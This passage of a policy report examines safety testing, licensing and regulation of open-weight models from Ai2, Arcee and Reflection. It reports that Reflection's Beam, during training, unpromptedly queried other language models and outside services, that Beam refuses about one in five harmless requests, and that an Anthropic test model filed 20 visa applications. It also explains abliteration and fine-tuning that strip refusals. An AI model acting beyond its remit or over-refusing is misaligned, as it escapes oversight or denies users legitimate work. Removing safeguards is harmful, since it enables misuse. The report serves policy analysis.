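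Answering a quiz question correctly is also different from helping someone carry out an attack. The appendix includes no exercise in which the model writes or corrects a laboratory procedure, and no assessment by biologists or chemists. It also has no hacking exercise, although Ai2 built Olmo 3 for coding and for calling outside software tools. The safety tables cover only the Think and Instruct models, not Olmo 3 Base or RL-Zero, a variant that Ai2 trained directly from the base model without the fine-tuning stages that teach refusals. Ai2 may have run further tests that it did not publish. OMAI's scientific and technical advisory boards could also have reviewed the models, but the project page doesn't describe what the boards do.

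Apertus, a family of fully open models from Switzerland, is a useful contrast because its developers publish about as much as Ai2 does. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they make an "abliterated" copy of every release candidate, meaning they disable refusals by finding the pattern inside the model that goes with refusing and editing it out. They test that copy and give outside evaluators early access to it. They must also finish a manual review before releasing the model. They keep the review criteria private, since a list of what makes a model useful for harm could itself help someone do harm, but they offer the review report on request. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how strict the review is. Still, the example shows that a fully open developer can test what a model will do without refusals before publishing it.

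The gaps in Ai2's testing probably matter little for Olmo 3 itself. It is a small model by 2026 standards, and Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size, answered 76 percent of the WMDP questions correctly in Ai2's comparison. But OMAI runs until 2030, and Ai2 now plans to put more effort into agents that can plan, use tools and act on their own. The current benchmarks consist of written prompts and check only the answers, so they would reveal little about the risks of such a system.

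### The ImpACT licences

Ai2 briefly graded releases by risk before publishing them. It introduced the ImpACT licences, named for impact, accountability, collaboration and transparency, in its August 2023 newsletter, before the first OLMo model (Ai2, 2023). Dumas, Nam and colleagues argued in *The AI2 ImpACT License Project* that laws such as the EU AI Act could take years to have an effect, whereas Ai2 could use licences at once.

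Under the scheme, a group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists assessed each "artifact", meaning a dataset or a model. They scored the likelihood and impact of six kinds of harm:

- discrimination and toxic language
- exposure of private or safety-critical information
- misinformation
- malicious uses, such as fraud and cyberattacks
- harm to people who trust a chatbot too much
- wider social and environmental harm, such as growing inequality

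They also considered how new and unusual the artifact was, and then graded it as low, medium or high risk. Ai2 tied the grade to what a user could do:

| Permission | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the artifact and build on it internally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share the original artifact | Yes | No | No |
| Share something built from it | Yes | Yes | No |

Anyone who shared an artifact, or something built from one, had to pass the licence's restrictions on to the next user. Ai2 also asked people to publish a short report on what they had built, covering its intended use, energy consumption, data sources and funding.

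The restrictions applied at every risk level. Ai2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024) prohibits use for military weapons, nuclear weapons technology, military surveillance, and real-time biometric identification by police in public places. A separate clause on export law covers chemical and biological weapons. The list does not include malware, although cyberattacks had counted towards the risk score. If a user broke the restrictions and did not fix the breach within 30 days, Ai2 could end the licence and publish the user's name. Dumas and colleagues expected enforcement to come mainly from other researchers' pressure, supported by legal action.

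In practice the controls were light. Ai2 graded Dolma, the three-trillion-token dataset it had prepared for OLMo, as medium risk. On the dataset's Hugging Face page, *Dolma*, applicants had to give their name, affiliation, location, email address and intended use. Access was then automatic, so nobody at Ai2 had to read the answers first. The licence did limit what users could do if they followed it. It barred them from passing the dataset on, although a headline in The Decoder, *AI2 releases Dolma, the largest open-source dataset for LLMs*, called it open-source.

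Ai2 soon moved away from the scheme. The licence for the first OLMo models, released in early 2024, let developers use them freely, even commercially, according to OODA Loop's *AI2 open sources text-generating AI models*. On 15 April 2024 Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, a standard open-data licence that requires little more than attribution. VentureBeat reported that the updated model, OLMo 1.7, was released under Apache 2.0.

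Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) gives feedback from researchers as the reason for changing Dolma's licence. Researchers had used the dataset in ways Ai2 hadn't expected, such as working out what data closed models had trained on, and they needed more flexible terms. Ai2 did not claim to have found that Dolma was less risky than it had thought, and it acknowledged that its tools for removing personal information and hateful content were imperfect. The change also covered people who had downloaded Dolma under the old licence.

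Ai2 probably lost little protection by dropping the legal terms, since a malicious user could have typed a false name into the form. The assessment that preceded those terms was more useful. Ai2 could have kept a panel that scored each model for malicious use, and published its findings, while still releasing everything under Apache 2.0. Olmo 3's safety scores come with no such assessment.

Ai2 has since relied on general guidance. Its *Responsible use guidelines* (2024), last updated that June, cover its models, datasets and applications. They prohibit uses such as incitement to violence, fraud, phishing, malicious code and attempts to extract personal information from a model. The list of prohibited uses is only illustrative, and it includes plagiarism and spam but not biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The guidelines exempt any use solely for scientific research and development.

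The guidelines probably do not bind someone who has downloaded a model under Apache 2.0, which does not limit how people use the software. Ai2 reserves the right to end a user's access, but it can do this only for services it hosts. Ai2 therefore has less legal control over Olmo 3 than its 2023 licences would have given it.

### What open training data adds

Ai2's main argument for trusting its models is that outsiders can examine how it made them. When it announced the OMAI award, it contrasted its models with ones that rely on closed data and cannot be inspected for high-stakes uses. For Olmo 3, it published the pretraining mix of roughly six trillion tokens and the nine-trillion-token pool from which it drew that mix. A biosecurity researcher could search this text for material on dangerous pathogens, which is impossible when a model's data is secret.

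In April 2025, Ai2 launched OlmoTrace, a tool that takes an answer from an Olmo model and finds training documents that contain matching text (Ai2, 2025). If the model produced a worrying set of instructions, a researcher could check whether it had copied them from a particular web page, which would help a developer decide what to leave out of the next model. Ai2 has also published decon, a program that searches training data for benchmark questions. An outsider could use it to check whether the WMDP questions had leaked into the data, which would make the model look more knowledgeable than it is.

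Open data also lets researchers remove a category of documents, train a new model with the published code, and compare it with the original. Ai2 estimates that one full run of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at market rates for computing. The experiment would cost much less with Olmicro. Its smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on a single eight-chip server, and the 1,707 checkpoints let researchers see when an ability first appears. However, small models may not show the dangerous abilities that matter, so results from them could miss what happens at larger sizes.

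Searching the training data doesn't replace testing the finished model. A match in OlmoTrace shows that the data contained similar text, but doesn't prove that the text caused the answer. A model can also combine facts from many harmless documents, so a search that finds nothing alarming is weak evidence that the model can't help with something dangerous. If an outsider finds hazardous material and trains a new version without it, the original weights remain in circulation, and anyone can fine-tune the new version on the removed material.

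Openness also works as a safety check only if someone examines what is released. In November 2026, Ai2 credited its open releases with discoveries about the origins of a model's reasoning and the reuse of human-written text, among others. None of its examples concerned weapons or hacking, and it is unclear whether anyone has searched the Olmo data for material on either.

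## What does the Department of Energy require of Genesis-Science-1?

DOE controls what goes into GS1 and plans to supervise the model closely inside its laboratories, but it has published no condition that the finished weights must meet. The public documents do not require Arcee to test for dangerous capabilities, and they name no official who must approve the release. Such terms could be in the agreement between DOE and Arcee, which neither partner appears to have published.

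### How DOE and Arcee divide the work

Besides training GS1, Arcee will curate the training data, build the software the model will run in, and conduct "evaluation and release", according to its press release of 23 July 2026 (Arcee AI, 2026). The laboratories will design their own evaluations.

Both partners will therefore evaluate GS1, but the evaluations they describe measure scientific usefulness. In a successful run, the model must carry a piece of research from plan to report, change course when the evidence changes, recover when a tool fails, and leave a record that another researcher can inspect. Laboratory scientists then judge whether the result is sound. Few companies could set such tests alone. But DOE would learn little about misuse from them, since a model that can finish a difficult chemistry workflow for an honest researcher can probably finish it for anyone else.

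A risk evaluation would fit this arrangement with little change. Laboratory staff could write the tasks, as they already do for the scientific tests, and Arcee could run them before the release. Selected contributors also get early access to the model during development, so people outside both organisations could notice a hazard before the public has the weights. DOE and Arcee do not explain what contributors should do about a hazard they find, or whether it could delay the release.

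When the U.S. Department of Energy widened the project into Genesis Open Models in August, it listed "responsible AI" among its principles, along with open science and reproducibility. It did not define the term or set a test for it.

### What can go into the model

The earliest control is DOE's release review, which data, software and logs from the national laboratories must pass before they enter the programme. The announcements give no criteria, but reviews of this kind usually look for classified, export-controlled or proprietary information. The review happens before training, so if DOE excludes a set of weapons-related simulations, nobody can extract them from the model's weights later.

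Reviewers decide whether each file can leave the laboratory, but the model learns from thousands of these files together, along with everything else Arcee has collected. Files that are harmless individually could still together teach the model a skill useful for causing harm, and only a test of the trained model would detect that.

Material from outside DOE goes through the five gates. DOE names the gates without explaining them, but the application form indicates roughly what reviewers look at. Applicants describe the scientific work and why it matters, explain what material is ready, name the experts available to support it, and propose terms of use. The form collects only descriptions, so applicants share nothing sensitive at that stage. DOE says on its portal that it governs the process, with input from academic, laboratory and industry partners.

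None of the gates is about misuse. The closest is "Rights and handling", which lets a contributor specify how others must treat sensitive material. Arcee AI writes that contributors keep ownership of what they share and set the terms for its use, so a university could forbid anyone to pass on its raw data. But once Arcee has trained on that data and published the weights, the university has no practical way to control what others do with the capabilities the model gained from it.

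The reviewers also had little time. DOE moved the application deadline for foundation-stage data, the scientific text and code used early in training, from 6 August to 14 August. Selected contributors had to deliver by 28 August, which left two weeks for the remaining reviews and the deliveries. For post-training material, the gap was 20 days. DOE may have reviewed early applications as they arrived, but the schedule left little time to study how a dataset might change what the model can do. DOE expects to open further application windows every three months, and data from those will probably go into later models unless GS1 is still in training.

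DOE also invites organisations to offer whole open-weight models, either for others to fine-tune or for immediate use. It asks interested parties to send an email and says it expects "transparent provenance", meaning a clear account of where a model came from. In the August notice, DOE adds that this should include training data and evaluation procedures developed through the initiative. Laboratories need this information for security, to know who could have tampered with a model. Arcee also stresses provenance in arguing for American models over Chinese ones, saying that a national laboratory has to consider who trained a model, under what licence, and which country's laws apply to the developer. However, provenance does not show whether a model could help with an attack.

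### How the laboratories will run it

GS1 is meant to work for long stretches on tasks such as updating old simulation code or managing a series of supercomputer runs. It will therefore operate inside what DOE and Arcee call a governed execution system. Only approved tools will run, in sandboxes, isolated environments that keep mistakes from spreading to other systems. The system will save the model's progress, handle retries, and record each prompt, tool call, code change and conclusion. GS1 will not have blanket access to DOE's systems.

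Help Net Security reported that Reflection's model Beam, when it had web access, began to look for other language models and send them questions, and to call outside services that read text from images, although nobody had set it browsing tasks in that phase of training. This behavior would be a serious problem in a laboratory if the questions contained unpublished data. That is a good reason to run a model of this type in a sandbox with a log, which would stop the behavior or at least reveal it.

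People will also approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources. "Publication" most likely means publishing a scientific result that the model helped to produce, rather than publishing GS1's weights, because DOE and Arcee mention these approvals in their description of the execution system, next to the sandboxes and the limits on access. They don't say whether the approvers will be laboratory staff or Arcee's.

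These controls apply to the system around the model, which is not part of the download. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* says that open weights don't remove the need for permissions, evaluations, sandboxing and audit logs, and that the institution responsible for the work must design and enforce them. That is a sensible division of responsibility for a national laboratory with a security office, but someone who downloads the weights at home has no institution to enforce the controls and can run the model without them.

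| Control | What it governs | Who operates it | Effect after a stranger downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release review | Laboratory material that can enter training | DOE | Excluded material stays out, but the user can train the model on other data |
| Five gates | Outside contributions | DOE, with advice from partners | Same as for the release review |
| Sandboxed execution system | The model's tools and the record of its work | The institution running GS1 | None unless the user builds something similar |
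| Human approval | Decisions on safety, security, publication and resources | Not named | None unless the user chooses to ask for it |

Arcee plans to publish some workbenches with the weights. Each workbench is a package of code, data, tools and logs that recreates a real research workflow. Neither partner has said whether the execution system will be public. If it is, careful users elsewhere, such as hospitals or universities, could adopt it, but malicious users would leave it out.

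### Does anyone in government approve the release?

The obvious place for such a rule would be the order that created the Genesis Mission, which Black Engineer's *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026) identifies as Executive Order 14363. The order came more than eight months before DOE launched Genesis Open Models. In their announcements of GS1, DOE and Arcee cite it only for the mission's origin and attribute no rule on security, licensing or safety testing to it. If the order places such duties on partners, DOE has not explained how they apply to weights that anyone can download.

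DOE writes more directly about safety testing in its April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*. The team, which draws on all 17 national laboratories, builds open tools and benchmarks to test each model's "robustness, generalizability, scientific validity, and safety". It also keeps a secure catalogue of models and AI agents, with a card describing each one. The fact sheet covers the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. DOE therefore has people who could judge whether a model's knowledge of nuclear physics is dangerous, which few other funders of open models have.

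The fact sheet is still weak evidence of a release condition. DOE wrote it three months before announcing GS1, and it mainly covers models that DOE tunes for its own scientists. It doesn't define safety, which in a laboratory could mean that an AI agent won't damage an instrument. It sets no minimum score and no consequence for a poor result. It also doesn't cover licences or who approves the publication of weights. Because the catalogue is secure, outsiders may never see safety results the team records there.

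In October, DOE published Genesis Agent Skills, a free, publicly downloadable package of guidance for AI coding tools. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), it covers AI safety and the evaluation and monitoring of agents, among other subjects, so a researcher could ask a coding assistant to check a program for safety problems. This could improve practice across the laboratories, but DOE does not require anyone to use the package before releasing a model.

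Ownership probably doesn't give DOE another means of control. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026) reports that across Genesis projects, teams keep ownership of their inventions and the government receives rights to use them. If GS1 follows that pattern, DOE could run the model however it likes but could not use ownership to stop Arcee from publishing it. The GS1 announcements don't say who will own the model or what licence will cover the weights.

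DOE has practical leverage because Arcee wants laboratory data and scientists' time, and DOE could make either depend on a risk evaluation. That leverage is weaker for GS1, because DOE and its partners have probably already handed over much of what they had to offer. The first contributors of post-training material had to deliver it by mid-September. NSF, by contrast, still had most of OMAI's money to commit in mid-2026. DOE's position is better for the next model, because Arcee will presumably want more data and DOE could add a condition at one of the regular contribution windows.

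### Arcee's record with Trinity

Arcee is responsible for evaluating GS1 before release, so the company's own practices matter. GS1 builds on the next generation of Arcee's Trinity models. The best-known current model is Trinity-Large-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers and specialises in agent tasks. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that it has about 400 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for each token, and an Apache 2.0 licence. Arcee may well choose the same licence for GS1.

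The Decoder took Trinity's scores from its model card, the summary sheet that a developer publishes with a model. Trinity scored 91.9 on PinchBench, a test of agents, just behind Claude Opus 4.6 (93.3), a leading closed model at the time. The gap was wider on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where Trinity scored 76.3 and Opus 4.6 scored 89.2. The article also describes how Arcee kept training stable, based on the company's technical report.

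None of this shows whether Arcee tested Trinity for help with weapons or hacking. The GS1 announcements don't either. In them, Arcee cites Trinity as proof that it can take a model from data preparation to deployment, and lists evaluation as one of the stages but mentions no safety test. Any results would normally be in the model card or the technical report. This uncertainty makes Arcee's record harder to judge than Reflection's or that of Ai2, whose report includes a table of safety scores.

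Trinity's development suggests that Arcee, a small company, has strong reasons to spend its limited money and time on improving its models rather than on safety work DOE doesn't ask for. The training run cost about $20 million, roughly half of all the venture capital the company had raised, and Arcee introduced several fixes for unstable training at once because it was short of time. GS1 is about two and a half times as large as Trinity, and Arcee has promised DOE an accelerated schedule. If DOE wants a thorough risk evaluation, it will probably have to allow time for it and contribute laboratory staff.

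GS1 does not seem to have come out by early December 2026. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a web page updated on 18 September 2026, listed the initiative's August launch as its latest news about open models. No risk evaluation of GS1 is public, which is unsurprising for an unfinished model. The technical report will be the first real evidence of what Arcee and the laboratories tested.

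### Reflection AI and Beam

DOE's partnership with Reflection AI began in May 2026, five months before Reflection had a model to publish. Misha Laskin, Reflection's chief executive, told Axios that scientists need full access to a model to understand and adapt it. Reflection supplies models and uses DOE's computing, and the two may also work together in other ways. Axios did not mention any safety test, condition on releases or role for DOE in deciding when weights become public. The partnership rests on a memorandum of understanding, so it may have no such detailed terms.

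The partnership probably did not pay for Beam. CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* reported that Reflection had signed a deal earlier in the year for computing capacity at Colossus 2, a data centre run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates the rent at about $150 million a month. With that much computing capacity, Reflection had little need for DOE's machines for training.

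Reflection evaluated Beam for serious risks. It had not finished red-teaming when it announced the model on 5 October, and it published the weights 11 days later. The promised safety results are in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), dated November. So either an earlier version accompanied the weights, or people could download Beam for some weeks before they could read the full results.

Reflection rated Beam "Limited" under its own Open Safety Framework for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control, and offensive hacking. A model is Limited if it does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose. This is a marginal-risk standard, so the level of capability that counts as Limited can rise whenever another developer publishes stronger weights.

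Reflection used biology tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare Beam with 12 other open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. In the first four tests, the model answers questions and its score is compared with that of human experts. In the last, an agent with software tools divides a DNA sequence into fragments that a laboratory could order and join back together.

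| Test | Subject | Beam (% correct) | Expert reference (%) | Beam's rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 48.5 | 33 | 8 |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 37.9 | 14 | 8 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions | Practical virology | 52.0 | 21.1 | Tied for 3 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with dangerous human pathogens | 61.0 | 31 | 1 |
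| ABC-Bench Fragment Design | Designing DNA fragments | 82.1 | None | 11 |

Beam came first on the test closest to biological weapons, which asks about laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential misuse. It beat GLM-5.2 by only 0.3 percentage points, and all 13 models scored well above the experts, with the weakest at 48.3 percent. Other open models already provide nearly as much of this knowledge, so the Limited rating is defensible on Reflection's definition. The absolute scores could still worry a reader, because freely available models now outscore specialists on questions about handling dangerous viruses.

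These scores are better evidence of capability than the single number Ai2 reported for Olmo 3, because Reflection separated general biology from virology and pathogen work, ran every test three times, and checked how much refusals lowered one of the scores. On World-Class Biology, Beam refused 4.9 percent of the time, and leaving out those refusals raised its score from 37.9 to 39.8 percent. Removing the model's guardrails would therefore probably add little to its knowledge scores, but it could matter much more on requests that Beam usually refuses. Reflection appears to have run each model as released, at its recommended settings, and its method for the biology tests does not include a version of Beam trained not to refuse.

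Reflection acknowledges that the tests also can't show whether a person with Beam's help would succeed in a laboratory. The fragment task has only ten DNA sequences. Beam passed 23 of the 28 attempts it completed and solved each sequence at least once. A second task in the same benchmark measures whether an agent can alter a sequence to get past DNA suppliers' screening, the safeguard that the AI Action Plan proposes to strengthen.

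Reflection taught Beam to refuse in a separate process. It made two specialist versions of the partly trained model, one for capability and one for safety and alignment, then trained the final model to imitate both. The goals of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones conflicted throughout. During reinforcement learning, the safety version's rate of refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3 percent in relative terms, while its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5 percent. Merging the two versions then reversed most of both changes. In Reflection's own conversational tests, the released model refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and answers 81.5 percent of harmless ones.

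That balance could be a problem for DOE, because a model that refuses almost one in five harmless requests on a safety test may also refuse legitimate questions from scientists who work on toxins or nuclear materials. A laboratory could fine-tune Beam to answer them, since customisation is the point of the partnership. Anyone else can do the same, and nobody has to use Reflection's tools to check the guardrails afterwards.

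Reflection also filtered its pretraining data, mostly to remove duplicates, personal information and sexual content. It plans to add filters for individual kinds of harm, which suggests that it did not specifically remove hazardous biology from Beam's data. DOE's release review for GS1 could screen laboratory material for hazardous biology more thoroughly, though DOE has not said that it will screen the rest of Arcee's training data.

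Two private companies, Gray Swan and Irregular, also tested Beam. Gray Swan tested its resistance to adversarial prompts, and Irregular tested its hacking ability. The report lists no outside evaluation by a DOE laboratory or other government body. Reflection AI has argued that safety comes from open scientific work and not from "security through obscurity", and publishing these results is consistent with that. But Reflection wrote the framework, chose the comparison models and decided that Beam met its threshold for release. DOE had a partnership with the company throughout those months, and there is no public sign that it asked for any of this work or reviewed it.

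## Do federal testing and state AI laws reach these models?

Federal testing and state AI laws hardly reach these models. The federal testing programme is voluntary, measures only hacking ability and reportedly leaves out open-weight models. The California and New York laws apply to models trained with far more computing power than Ai2 or Arcee has used for any model it has described in detail. The EU AI Act covers models of this size, but it imposes few requirements on developers who release them under open licences.

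### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding software vulnerabilities. The order gave several agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. One was to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, including a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models qualify.

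The second task was to create a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

This procedure assumes that a model reaches the government first, then a small group of partners, and then everyone else. An open-weight developer can also release in stages, as DOE and Arcee are doing by giving selected contributors early access to GS1. But once the weights are public, the developer can't restrict access again, so a review before publication matters more for an open model than for a hosted one.

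The benchmark's scope is a bigger gap for scientific models, because the order concerns only cyber capabilities. Reflection's Beam ranked first of 13 open models on a test of work with dangerous pathogens, but a result like that would not make a model "covered". The order also doesn't name DOE among the agencies that design the process, although DOE's laboratories employ nuclear weapons specialists.

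CAISI looks at more kinds of risk. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it has voluntary agreements with major AI developers to test their models before release, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The order does not mention CAISI, but it requires consultation with the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and the firm writes that the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. Neither Ai2 nor Arcee appears to have announced an agreement with CAISI. Without an agreement, CAISI can still download and test any open-weight model, as it did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, but only after the model has been released to the public.

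Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for publishing a model. That limits the authority agencies can claim under that section, but it doesn't stop NSF or DOE from putting a release condition in an award, because a recipient agrees to an award's terms in exchange for support. The order also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. A developer might still cite section 3(c) as evidence that the administration dislikes release conditions.

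### What officials told companies on 4 August

Officials presented the framework at a closed White House meeting on 4 August. The invited companies included Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to a Reuters report cited in UDN's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用*. Ai2, Arcee and Reflection are not among those named.

*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal the same day, reported that the framework asks for pre-release testing only of closed American models that benchmarks show to have state-of-the-art cybersecurity and hacking abilities. American open-weight models are exempt. Submission is voluntary, but industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later. The exemption therefore frees open-weight developers from the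 informal pressure to submit.

All public information about the exemption comes from unnamed people. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) relies on three people familiar with the policy, who described private conversations to POLITICO. Bloomberg's report, which NDTV Profit published as *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*, also relies on anonymous sources, and the White House had no immediate comment for it. Three newsrooms reported the same central point, so it is probably right, although they may have shared some sources.

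The reports differ on how far the exemption extends. The Journal described it as covering American open models, while Bloomberg's sources said the government would not test Chinese open-weight models either. Ai2 and Arcee are American, so they would be exempt on both accounts.

*China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, the Straits Times' copy of the Bloomberg report, quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as seeing a "tremendous role" for open-source models. He also argued that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours. His remarks are consistent with an exemption from testing, but he did not confirm one.

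Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that officials had explained the rules to a few companies but not to the public. Without publication, a small developer that was not at the meeting can't check whether its own release is exempt or on what terms.

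The exemption may also lapse as models improve. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a second-hand account by China's state news agency based on American press reports, says that open-weight models exempt at first might face review after a breakthrough in capability. Nobody has published what would count as a breakthrough or who would decide. If officials noticed the breakthrough only after the weights were public, they could use a review to warn potential victims but could not recall the model.

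For now the exemption probably makes no difference to Olmo 3 or Trinity. The Journal's sources thought even Meta and SpaceX might fall outside the definition of state-of-the-art cyber capability, and both have far more computing than Ai2 or Arcee. The exemption could matter for a later GS1 or for models Ai2 builds in the last years of OMAI.

### What changed by December 2026

In October, Trump set up a task force on AI policy called the Super Intelligence Force, using his administration's new term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February 2027. Stan (2026) wrote in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. They did commission a report from the president's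 science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The report could extend federal attention to the biological risks that the June order leaves out.

The task force has pushed hardest on incident reporting. After Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, the task force declared that reporting and fixing such incidents was a national security duty and not voluntary, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report. The statement included no way to check compliance and no penalty. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders, is to build the reporting system. On 17 October, Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration,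 according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, so the duty looks more like a White House demand than a legal requirement.

Incident reporting only partly suits open-weight models. A developer can report what it sees during training and testing, such as Beam sending unprompted questions to other language models. After release, however, Ai2 has no record of what people do with copies of Olmo on their own computers. It would learn about misuse from the news, a victim or the police, if at all.

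The administration has also set dates under the White House accord of September, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to meet minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Meta and Nvidia publish open weights, so auditors may examine some open models. Nvidia helps pay for OMAI, but that doesn't make Ai2 a party to the accord, and neither Arcee nor Reflection was at the meeting.

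No public report indicates that the White House has withdrawn the exemption for open models. Testing was still voluntary in mid-November, when Representative Josh Gottheimer argued for making it mandatory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November. It would require developers of covered models to give the NSA access before release, and the review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. The bill is in committee.

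Other members of Congress want to write CAISI into law. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that, before the new Democratic majority takes over on 3 January, House Republicans hoped to pass a bill giving CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The money could let CAISI test more models, including open ones, but would not by itself require developers to wait for the results before releasing a model.

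### California, New York and Illinois

Several states have written rules for developers of the largest models, and these rules bind a developer whether or not it takes federal money. Congress could override them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, noted Politico's report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking one federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws.

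California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the country's first law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). The count includes later fine-tuning by the developer. Because training only has to have begun, a developer can come under the law before its model is finished, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

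A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

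The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes affiliates in its revenue test and defines an affiliate by control. Nvidia helps pay for OMAI but does not appear to control Ai2, so its revenue should not count towards Ai2's. Ai2 is a nonprofit and Arcee is a small startup, so neither is likely to have revenue near $500 million.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, so a company that released a large enough open model would have the same duties as one that kept its model on its own servers. Those duties are mostly about disclosure. A developer could publish an honest account of an alarming test result and still release the model, because the law doesn't require state approval or set a maximum level of risk.

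New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed defined large developers by their spending on computing and exempted accredited universities doing academic research. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds but a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The university exemption would not have covered Ai2, a research institute, but it could have covered Ai2's four academic partners.

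Illinois's SB 315 appears to target the same large developers. It would reach Ai2 or Arcee only if its compute threshold were far below California's.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's law applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, including a foreign developer who offers a free download. It has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a text-generating model is general-purpose. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission.

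If a general-purpose model is below that second threshold and has a free and open licence, its developer does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The developer still needs a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the training content. Ai2 already publishes its training data, so the summary should take it little work. Arcee may find the summary harder to write if some of GS1's laboratory material is confidential.

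The open-source exemption ends when a model counts as a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate it with methods that include adversarial testing, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties come closest to the risk evaluation missing from the public terms of OMAI and GS1. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations, provided its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above that threshold.

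The law exempts models built and used only for scientific research. OMAI and GS1 are scientific projects, but the exemption probably doesn't cover them, because a licence such as Apache 2.0 allows any use. The rules also do little about someone who fine-tunes away a model's refusals. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

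| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Treatment of open or research models | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million for the fullest duties | No exemption for open weights | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | Exception for university research in the version first passed | 1 January 2027 |
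| EU AI Act | About 10^23 for general-purpose models, more than 10^25 for systemic risk | None | Fewer duties for open licences below 10^25; exemption for models used only in research | 2 August 2025 |

### How much computing the models used

Published figures are enough to estimate how far these models fall below the thresholds. A common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

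The 6 is approximately the number of operations training performs on each active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

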